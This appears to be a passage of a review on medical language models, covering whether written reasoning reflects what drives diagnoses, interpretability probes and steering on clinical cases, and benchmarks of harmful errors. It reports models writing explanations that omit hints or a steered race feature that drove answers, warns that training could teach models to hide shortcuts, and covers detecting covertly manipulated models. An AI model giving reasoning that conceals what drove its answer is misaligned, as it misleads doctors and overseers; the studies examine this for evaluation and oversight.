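Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning can show how a model reached its answer. A network's computation is spread over billions of numbers, so a few sentences about it must leave most of it out. On this view, an explanation that omits a hint the model used may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Suppose a hint about scarring leads a model to give more weight to the invented patient's platelets. The model then writes that the platelets and the AST suggest scarring, and recommends a scan. Those written steps may really have led to the recommendation, even though the text does not mention the hint that prompted them.

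Zaman and Srivastava ran their main experiments on three small models (three to eight billion parameters), using general questions that take several steps of reasoning. They report that the findings also hold for larger models and for models trained to reason. Under the usual hint test, at least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these explanations with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the text had influenced those answers without mentioning the hint. In another test, they trained the models to forget individual steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

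They also sampled many explanations for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, close to 90% of cases had at least one explanation out of 16 in which Gemma 3 4B mentioned it. They take this to mean that many explanations leave out the hint for lack of space. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

The 90% figure sounds more reassuring than it is. If each explanation mentions the hint with probability p, then

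1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9, so p ≈ 0.13

A single explanation might therefore mention the hint as little as 13% of the time, and a doctor usually reads one explanation, not 16.

Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful explanation need not describe every internal computation, but they require it to include the critical causes. In a clinic, a hint that reverses the answer is surely one of those causes. A doctor who knew that the model had taken its diagnosis from a guess in the referral letter would trust the diagnosis less, even if the model cited many blood results in support. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint does not make the rest of the reasoning worthless, but the omission can still mislead a doctor.

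One concern is that developers who focus on hint tests will train models to mention hints, which is easier than making the reasoning reflect what drove the decision. Penalising a model for writing about its shortcuts may also teach it to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

### Changing a clinical detail

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered the medical content of the question. In August 2026 they audited 14 models on four benchmarks, including MedQA and MedMCQA, with 200 questions from each. A program changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report") or reversed its severity ("mild" became "severe"). Each model then answered the altered question. The main measure is the Chain-Decoupling Rate:

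CDR = (edits that the reasoning does not mention and that leave the answer unchanged) / (all edits)

One MedMCQA question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. The program then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, in which people who live at high altitude make too many red blood cells. The model chose acetazolamide again, and its new reasoning still began by calling the condition acute mountain sickness. The case counts towards the CDR because the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer did not change.

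The table gives the results for all 11 models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could analyse, and for two models with unusual patterns:

| Reasoning mentions the edit? | Answer changes? | All 11 models | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | Meditron-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 7.6% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 2.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| No | No (counts towards the CDR) | 72.9% | 50.9% | 25.6% |
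| No | Yes | 16.6% | 35.8% | 52.5% |

The overall rate of 72.9% covers only open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) have no CDR because the team saved their answers but not their reasoning. It is unknown how often a leading model of late 2026 would overlook such an edit.

The program detected mentions by searching the reasoning for the new word. One of the researchers checked a sample of the mentions it found, and about half were false alarms. When a language model checked for mentions by meaning instead, the overall rate was 74.3%, so this error hardly affects the total.

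A more serious difficulty is that the unchanged answer was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Acetazolamide, for example, is still the best of the four options for the chronic illness because it helps reduce the number of red blood cells. Changing the answer can even be dangerous. The clinicians agreed that ten of the 75 changed answers they reviewed were harmful.

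Xu and colleagues know this, and argue that the reasoning should reflect the edit even when the answer stays the same. That is reasonable for "acute" and "chronic", where the text was plainly about the wrong illness. It is less reasonable for a patient's age when age makes no difference to the question, because a good explanation leaves out irrelevant details.

The CDR is also not a measure of unfaithfulness. In the mountain sickness example, the model apparently misread the question, and its reasoning and answer both followed from that misreading. The reasoning may be a faithful record of the mistake, which a doctor reading it would see at once. An answer that changes when the reasoning shows no trace of the edit is more suspicious, and this happened in 16.6% of cases. A low CDR also doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. Meditron-7B has by far the lowest CDR, but more than half of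 its answers changed without any mention of the edit. It was also the least accurate model, with 24% of its answers correct.

In the table, the answer changed more often when the reasoning mentioned the edit (2.9 / 10.5, or 28%) than when it did not (16.6 / 89.5, or 19%). This is weak evidence of a connection between the written reasoning and the answer, because an important edit is more likely both to appear in the reasoning and to change the answer.

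### Editing the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues also tested the reasoning more directly, by altering it while keeping the question the same. They cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence, and had the model continue from there. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than about 1.6 percentage points. When they told nine open models to answer without writing any reasoning, the median model scored 0.4 points higher.

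These results are better evidence than the CDR that the text contributed little. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The models also still had the question, so they could ignore the damaged reasoning and solve the problem again. Some edits had nothing to do with medicine, such as an inserted reminder about the order of arithmetic operations. The number edits changed a figure by a random amount. Changing the invented patient's FIB-4 from 4.0 to 5.0, for example, would leave the risk high, so the advice should stay the same.

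How much the written reasoning matters may also depend on the question. A model can often answer an exam question from recall, without needing written steps. It may depend on them much more when it has to calculate an index, compare it with a threshold and adjust for the patient's age, so a finding that the text is unimportant for recall questions may not apply to these tasks. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the final answer, which is a weaker claim than saying that it misdescribes what did drive the answer.

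Tampering with the reasoning can also make it look more influential than it is. A model may change its answer because it follows whatever text it receives, even if its own reasoning normally has little influence on the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read both images and text, argues that this is a major source of error in such tests, and therefore controls for where the altered reasoning appears to come from.

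### When good reasoning accompanies correct diagnoses

A study of hospital patients in Johannesburg seems to offer more encouraging evidence. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the notes, laboratory results and scans of 300 real patients. For each patient, a panel of two specialists had agreed on a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Three language models then scored each tested model's diagnoses and reasoning from 1 to 5. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that diagnosis and reasoning are tightly connected, and that this rules out superficial pattern matching.

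The written reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A model could recognise hepatitis B from a familiar pattern of results and only then write a textbook justification. When the diagnosis was right, the justification would cite the same antibodies and liver enzymes as the specialists did, so the diagnosis and reasoning scores would both be high. When the diagnosis was wrong, the model would justify the wrong disease and both scores would be low. The two scores would be almost perfectly correlated even though the reasoning never influenced a diagnosis.

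The scoring makes a high correlation even more likely. The same jury scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning, and it was supposed to judge the reasoning by how well it matched the panel's. Reasoning that supports the wrong diagnosis can hardly match reasoning that supports the right one. The paper also states at one point that the jury did not see the panel's reasoning. If so, the jury had little besides the diagnosis to compare the model's reasoning with, and the two scores were even less independent.

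An accidental experiment in the same study gives better evidence of what caused the models' answers. The team discovered that it had supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read, and reran the cases with legible ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28, while Claude 4.1 Opus's hardly changed. Because the main change was the legibility of the reports, the comparison suggests that Gemini was using them and that Claude was getting little from them. It would be interesting to know how often Claude's reasoning cited the reports anyway.

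*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju et al., 2026) tested a model built on Gemma 4 31B on 434 written cases about mothers and children. In 94 of these, the model's first attempt did not produce a usable answer, usually because its reasoning reached the length limit. A program found a stated diagnosis in 75 of the unfinished texts. When the researchers had the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75.

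The text therefore predicted the answer well, which is useful for monitoring a model. But the model had its own unfinished text as input when it completed the answer, so it may have repeated the diagnosis from that text. It might also have settled on the diagnosis before it began writing. Adewuyi and colleagues distinguish their passive reading from an active intervention, in which researchers cut the reasoning short at different points and see what answer the model gives.

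### Consistent reasoning

People may trust a model's explanations more if it reasons in the same way about similar patients. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, diagnosed each case under three different prompts, producing 750 pieces of written reasoning. GPT-5.4 turned each piece into a graph. The points in the graph are items such as findings and diagnoses, and the lines show which findings support or count against which diagnoses.

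Patel grouped the cases by organ system and similarity, and compared the graphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.475 for cases in the same group and 0.472 for cases in different groups. For comparison, when GPT-5.4 extracted graphs twice from the same text, their similarity was 0.825. Graphs from different models were about as similar when both models were right (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484).

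Taken at face value, the models approach every case afresh. But about 89% of the similarity score comes from the form of the graphs, such as how often findings support diagnoses, which is much the same in any case. Patel therefore also measured clinical content alone, using the overlap between two lists:

overlap = (items on both lists) / (items on either list)

If one explanation cites AST, platelets and diabetes, and another cites AST, platelets and ALT, they share two of four items, an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap was 0.0021 within groups and 0.0006 between them, so the difference is real, but both figures are practically zero.

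The content measure is too unreliable to support a strong conclusion. When GPT-5.4 extracted the same text twice, the content overlap was only 0.43, so more than half of the apparent disagreement can arise with no difference in the reasoning. Small differences in wording are one likely reason, since "raised AST" and "AST of 80" count as different items. Matching by meaning raised the overlap of findings slightly, but the overlap stayed close to zero. Patel therefore claims only that the method detected no stable pattern, not that none exists. The study also has no comparison with doctors, who might reason quite differently about two rare lung diseases in the same group.

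Even a reliable measure of consistency would not show whether a model's explanations are faithful. A model could write out the FIB-4 formula for every patient with diabetes, which is perfectly consistent, without the result ever affecting its advice. Another model might recommend a scan for one patient because of the platelet count and for the next because of an enlarged spleen. Its reasoning would look less consistent, even though both explanations could be faithful.

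## Can the computation inside the model be inspected?

Researchers who have a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) can inspect the computation that produces an answer. Tests that alter a question or a line of reasoning and then check the answer leave that computation unexamined. Researchers with the weights can also change the computation, which helps them separate explanations that would fit the same answer equally well.

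### What researchers measure

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that update them. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and produces 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so a 1,000-token referral letter produces about 100 million. Most of these numbers have no clear meaning on their own, so every inspection method has to reduce them to something a person can interpret.

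A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Suppose a researcher has the activations for a thousand patient notes and knows which patients have a high FIB-4. A linear probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and computes

P(high FIB-4) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the list of activations. If the probe works on new notes, that layer contains the information. The model may still make no use of it, as the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns.

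A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Its training minimises

|h − h′|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where z is the list of features, h′ is the activations rebuilt from that list, and λ sets how hard the training pushes features towards zero. With few features active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as pregnancy. A person or another language model labels the feature by reading the passages that activate it most. To find out whether it affects the answer, researchers turn it up or down while the model runs, which they call steering.

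To use activation patching, a researcher could run the model on the invented patient, whose platelet count of 150 gives a FIB-4 of 4.0, and again with the count changed to 300, which gives a FIB-4 of 2.0. The researcher would then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the model stops recommending a scan, its advice depended on something in that layer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that these results, too, can depend on the method used to patch the activations and score the effect.

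An attribution graph traces a single answer. Researchers build a copy of the model in which interpretable features replace part of each layer, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Correlation or cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and known labels | A prediction of the label | Correlation |
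| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A list of active features | Correlation, unless researchers also steer a feature |
| Activation patching | Activations from two runs | The change in the answer | Cause |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and a simplified copy of the model | A diagram of contributions to the next word | Cause within the copy; a hypothesis about the real model |

### The pre-eclampsia case

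The best-known medical example is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short case about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, and another leading candidate was protein in the urine.

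Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The prompt never names the condition. The model could have reached its answer by a shortcut if words such as "pregnant" and "headache" often precede "visual disturbances" in its training text. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that, in that case, the graph should link the prompt's words directly to the answer.

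In the main path, features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the other findings activated a group of features that respond to discussions of pre-eclampsia. These then activated features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia, including the two leading answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time. Pregnancy contributed by far the most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, while the pain and the liver enzymes contributed only weakly. A written explanation that listed all the findings would not show these differences.

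The graph describes the simplified copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features. The features for the condition's symptoms became less active, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the unstated diagnosis helped to cause the original answer. Strong random interference might also have changed the answer, but it would be unlikely to produce a sensible question about the rival diagnosis.

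The results were less clear in one of three further cases, in which the model suggested asking a 45-year-old man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. It justified the question by writing that chest pain could indicate a heart attack or a similar emergency. The graph contained features for such emergencies, but the patient's listed symptoms contributed little to them. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses or had produced a question that suits most heart patients.

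The researchers chose all four cases because the symptoms were textbook, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even a successful graph is incomplete. It contains "error nodes", which stand for whatever the copy of the model fails to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. It also does not explain the attention patterns that determine which earlier words the model draws on.

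*Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents similar graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, before and after medical training. In one case, the original model had a direct path from fever, weight loss and thrush (a yeast infection) to HIV, the right answer, but it gave more weight to a chain from fever through flu and pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis. That chain is wrong because pneumococcal bacteria don't cause tuberculosis. After training, the main path ran through opportunistic infections and immune deficiency to HIV.

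The new path is medically sounder, but accuracy on a diagnostic benchmark rose only from 50.8% to 52.3%. A path with more steps also does not necessarily show better reasoning, since in the original graph the shortcut was right and the multi-step chain was wrong. Tan and colleagues classified the correct and incorrect reasoning features by hand, using only ten cases.

### Age, gender and race

Other researchers have studied where a model represents facts about the patient. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, combined four methods, including patching, on five open models. In Llama 3.3 70B, they placed the processing of age in the first few layers and most other medical knowledge in the first half of the model. At one layer, the representation of age changed abruptly between 17 and 18, which suggests that the model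 separates children from adults there. Such maps are coarse, and for drug doses the likely location was the whole first half of the model.

Patching can also show whether these representations affect medical output. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied OLMo-7B-Instruct. When the model invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real US patients. The researchers took the activations for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them in layer 18 at the name of the disease. This had little effect at normal strength, but at double strength every invented patient was a man, and the rest of the case description hardly changed. Race was harder to alter because its representation was spread over more layers.

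The team then removed gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, inserted activations for "male" or "female" into the model, and asked it whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for "female". In a similar test of race, it answered yes 8.3 points more often for "Black" than for "white", although this gap varied widely between four wordings of the prompt. When the prompt stated the patient's race instead, the gap was 4.3 points. The inserted activations were also at double strength, so the 8.3-point gap may exaggerate the effect of race in ordinary use.

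Ahsan and colleagues also found that the correct diagnosis moved by an average of 0.24 places in the model's ranked list between male and female patients, and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but each comes from 500 answers about a single case, so they provide little evidence about how the model treats other patients.

### Comparing internal and stated reasoning

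Ahsan and colleagues intervened on a model's internal representations in February 2025, and a study from that November compared an internal cause with the written reasoning. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues write that they identified no clinical work that performs causal mediation on internal representations (intervening on them to see what they cause) or measures how far internal and stated reasoning diverge. The two earlier studies show that this is not true of the field as a whole. Jiang and colleagues do acknowledge that a single reviewer screened their sources and that their search was not exhaustive.

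In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (November 2025), Ahsan and Wallace applied sparse autoencoders to two small Gemma 2 models and found the feature that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They then amplified it while asking the models, for each of 500 hospital summaries, whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

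The prompt required the models to state the patient's race, and after the intervention they usually wrote that the patient was Black. But none of their explanations included race as a reason. The reasons given in one were stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

This is striking evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but the size of the effect should be interpreted with caution. Ahsan and Wallace chose how strongly to amplify the feature partly by how many "yes" answers resulted. The feature also responds to violence, so amplifying it may have directly suggested a violent patient as well as a Black one. Because the change was made inside the network, the summary contained nothing about race for an explanation to cite.

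*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) compares detecting manipulation from a model's activations with detecting it from the model's answers. The researchers manipulated Gemma 3 27B to omit a disease or covertly promote a drug, and used another system to translate its activations into plain language. In all eight conditions, a judge model detected the manipulation more often from the translation than from the answer, with almost no false alarms on unmanipulated cases.

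No study yet seems to have checked whether the diagnosis and findings a model cites are the ones that drove its answer across a large set of ordinary cases, with nothing planted in them. In the pre-eclampsia case, which is a single prompt, they partly were, since the model went on to name pre-eclampsia in its rationale.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

If a model's activations contain the right answer when its output is wrong, a hospital might be able to use them to catch mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 patient messages and vignettes, 144 of which described a hazard such as a drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time (an AUROC of 0.982). Basu and colleagues call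 the 53-point difference a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

That subtraction mixes two different measures, because an AUROC is not the share of hazards detected. The 45% is also too low. It came from a program that searched the replies for set phrases, and an improved version found that the model had flagged 73% of the hazards.

The probe's score may be inflated as well. A single physician wrote half of the cases, and these contained 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, nearly all harmless. A probe that recognised only which half a case came from would already have an AUROC of

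(132/144 + 188/256) / 2 ≈ 0.83

The probe did much better than that, so it probably detected something about the hazards themselves, but it would score lower than 0.982 on real messages alone.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations. Steerling-8B, the second model, is built around labelled medical concepts that a user can adjust.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
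|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching at high strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, "truthfulness" direction at high strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two interventions are nearly the same, since both push the activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones, at adjacent layers. Even the better one left 76% of the misses uncorrected, and the comparison excludes new false alarms on harmless cases. The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are weak evidence against the method in general, because the team had to train its own autoencoder on only 400 cases, and the result was not very sparse, with about 1,455 features active per token.

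Basu and colleagues suggest that a probe could still be useful as an alarm that sends a case to a human. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion outside medicine. Its probes detected faulty reasoning well, but inserting activations from correct reasoning made the output incoherent. An alarm doesn't need to find the cause of an error, but it needs testing on new hospitals and new kinds of cases, because a probe that has learned a pattern specific to its training set would fail there.

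The same caution applies to claims that a model has knowledge it fails to express. *MedProb* (2026) found that probes on general models answered questions about medical images more accurately than ordinary prompting did, and concluded that generating an answer suppresses knowledge the models have. But some of the probes' advantage may come from their training on labelled examples.

### Access and labels

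All these methods require access to the model's internals. Anthropic could examine Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. Outside researchers mostly use open models, often with fewer than ten billion parameters, and a hospital that uses ChatGPT or Claude through a website can't run any of these tests. Results from one model may not apply to another, or even to a different version of the same model. When Tan and colleagues applied the original Gemma's features to the medically trained version, the simplified copy almost never predicted the same next word as the medically trained model itself.

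Feature labels can also be misleading. A public database described one Gemma feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but Ahsan and Wallace found that it responded to replacement heart valves in hospital notes. Another feature, labelled as highway development, responded to blood vessels, probably because of the word "bypass". An auditor who relied on those labels would have dismissed both features as irrelevant to medicine.

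Automation can make labelling faster. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group and label features, and it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 simple geography questions. Those questions have one known intermediate step, such as the state that contains a city. For a patient with diabetes, a fatty liver and a slightly low platelet count, there is no such known step to check against, so a clinician would still have to judge whether the labelled path makes medical sense. None of these clinical studies tested whether doctors make fewer mistakes when they see such a graph or a probe's warning.

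## Which dangerous errors do average scores hide?

Few hospitals can inspect a model's internals, but any of them can ask how often its advice could injure a patient. An average score doesn't answer that question, because it usually treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose that two models each give advice on 1,000 patients:

| Advice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 950 | 920 |
| Wrong, could cause mild harm | 30 | 70 |
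| Wrong, could cause moderate harm | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong, could cause severe harm | 10 | 2 |

Model A scores 95% and Model B scores 92%, yet Model A makes five times as many severe errors. Frequency is how often a model makes an error, and severity is how badly the error could hurt the patient. To combine them in one number, someone has to decide how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error:

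total harm = Σ (errors at each severity × weight of that severity)

With weights of 1, 8 and 24, Model A's total is 30 + 80 + 240 = 350 and Model B's is 70 + 64 + 48 = 182.

Some errors are errors of commission, meaning harmful advice, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. Others are errors of omission, meaning a failure to mention or recommend something the patient needs. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice because every sentence in the reply may still be true, as when a doctor asks about the invented patient's diabetes tablets and the reply never mentions the liver. Multiple-choice exams hardly test for omissions because the right answer is always on the page.

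### NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to count both kinds of error. They started with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford, and changed details to protect patients' privacy. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, and physicians condensed these into 4,249 actions, such as a particular antibiotic at a particular dose. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A reply, whether from a model or a physician, should recommend actions rated 7 or higher and avoid those rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe.

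The 2026 revision of the study reports on 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, so every model did better than inaction. But the weakest model looks worse when its severe omissions are counted only against the cases where one was possible. Doing nothing can only cause omissions, so there were 37 such cases out of 100. If 80% of the model's severe errors were omissions, it made a severe omission in roughly 20 of those 37 cases.

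The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. The model grader often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the doctor who asked the question. The weights of 1, 8 and 24 in the example above come from NOHARM. Wu and colleagues chose them because the resulting model rankings were stable, so the weights are not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

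The clinical tools had the lowest error rates, which supports the disputed claim that they outperform general models. The study did not assess the tools' citations.

The team also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with access still scored lower than many models working alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out its appropriate advice. Adding all its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the original plans or the model's advice alone. The scoring rewards complete lists of actions, which suits models better than busy doctors, although both had nearly the same instructions.

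A second model can also catch some omissions. In NOHARM, models revised their own answers, revised another model's answer or merged several answers into one. These methods helped only when a strong model did the final review. Reviewing a different model's answer raised the overall score by 2.6 points more than self-review did, probably because models from different developers miss different things.

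### Safety and effectiveness as separate scores

A benchmark can also report safety separately from general quality. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* with CSEDB, a set of 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 hospital departments. Thirty-two specialists revised the questions and wrote the marking criteria. The benchmark has 30 metrics, each weighted from 1 to 5. Seventeen concern safety, such as lethal drug interactions, and 13 concern effectiveness, such as follow-up plans.

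Six models from mid-2025 averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. Their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios (those with a weight of 4 or 5). Wang and colleagues conclude that the safety of general models lags behind their effectiveness.

The way answers were marked may explain part of both gaps. In the published list of metrics, 15 of the 17 safety metrics are all-or-nothing, while 10 of the 13 effectiveness metrics give partial credit. (The article's text gives different counts.) Every metric with a weight of 4 or 5 is all-or-nothing, so the high-risk questions were marked more strictly.

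Claude 3.7 Sonnet also lowers the averages a great deal. It scored 0.10 for diagnosing common diseases and 0.01 for lethal drug interactions. A technical problem seems likely, because it was a leading model at the time and could surely diagnose more than a tenth of common diseases. The other five models averaged roughly 63% for safety.

MedGPT had the highest safety score, 0.912, almost 0.2 above the next model. Its developer, Medlinker, employs the study's first author and several of its other authors. Even if Medlinker never trained MedGPT on the questions, a developer that helps write the criteria knows what a good answer should contain. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers and was also one of the best-scoring general models. The ranking therefore needs confirmation from a team with no stake in it.

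CSEDB also shows how an average can hide a model's worst answers. On 60 of its questions, it measured reliability as HealthBench does, by taking the worst score among several answers to the same question. DeepSeek-R1's worst score was 0.6–0.8 with one to three attempts and about 0.4 with ten. MedGPT's fell by about a third.

### The most heavily weighted criteria

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested newer models on five very difficult cases. Clinicians wrote 184 criteria for these cases and weighted each from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical).

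| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The models met only 32.4–41.7% of the critical criteria, and every model failed the same 55 of the 108. Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, because the models did best on the least important criteria. But that pattern depends on the 11 criteria with weights of 1 or 2. Among the other 173, the pass rate hardly varied with weight, and Gemini did slightly better on critical criteria than on those with a weight of 3 or 4. The models were apparently good at easy requirements such as formatting and much worse at everything else.

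The scores are also low partly because the researchers kept a case only if the three models averaged below 0.60 on it. One case, about a woman with pre-eclampsia, asthma and twins, accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Without it, the share of critical criteria missed by all three models falls from 51% to 31% (22 of 70). No doctors attempted the cases, so the results don't show how the models compare with doctors.

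The individual mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Labetalol is a standard drug for high blood pressure in pre-eclampsia, but it can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. According to the paper, the models ruled it out when they should have assessed how severe the asthma was and weighed the risk of the drug against the danger of untreated high blood pressure. Such cautious-sounding advice can deprive a patient of a useful treatment.

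Rubrics treat dangerous errors differently. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, weights every criterion equally and acknowledges that this doesn't capture severity. HealthBench deducts points for harmful advice but lets a model earn them back elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues recommend weighting criteria by importance and capping the score after a serious safety error, however good the rest of the answer is.

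### Do dangerous errors fall as accuracy rises?

Developers can raise accuracy with a larger model, retrieved documents or more computation per question. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a framework they call SaFE-Scale to test whether these changes also reduce dangerous errors. A radiologist labelled every option in 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, marking the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. The team then ran 34 models locally on the questions under six conditions.

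In the table, "dangerous overconfidence" means a model chose a risky wrong answer and mostly repeated it when asked again. The fourth column shows high-risk errors as a share of all wrong answers.

| What the model received | Wrong answers | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 26.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| Retrieved text | 24.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
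| Report from a multi-step search | 21.9% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 26.0% | 10.6% | 41% | 6.0% |
| Radiologist's explanation of the answer | 5.9% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3% |

High-risk errors fell about as fast as errors in general, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. Under every condition, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk. The best evidence that overall accuracy can improve while dangerous errors increase comes from the multi-step search. Compared with simple retrieval, it reduced wrong answers by 2.1 percentage points but raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3 points. The rise in high-risk errors is only one or two questions out of 200 for a typical model, so the increase in overconfidence is more convincing.

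Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the evidence a model receives than on the model. They attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the evidence condition and only 8% to the model's family, such as Qwen or Llama. But two of the six conditions practically gave the answer away, which inflates the 45%. A family also contains both small and large models, so differences in size within a family fall into the unexplained 43%, not the 8%. The study therefore provides little evidence that larger models are no safer than smaller ones.

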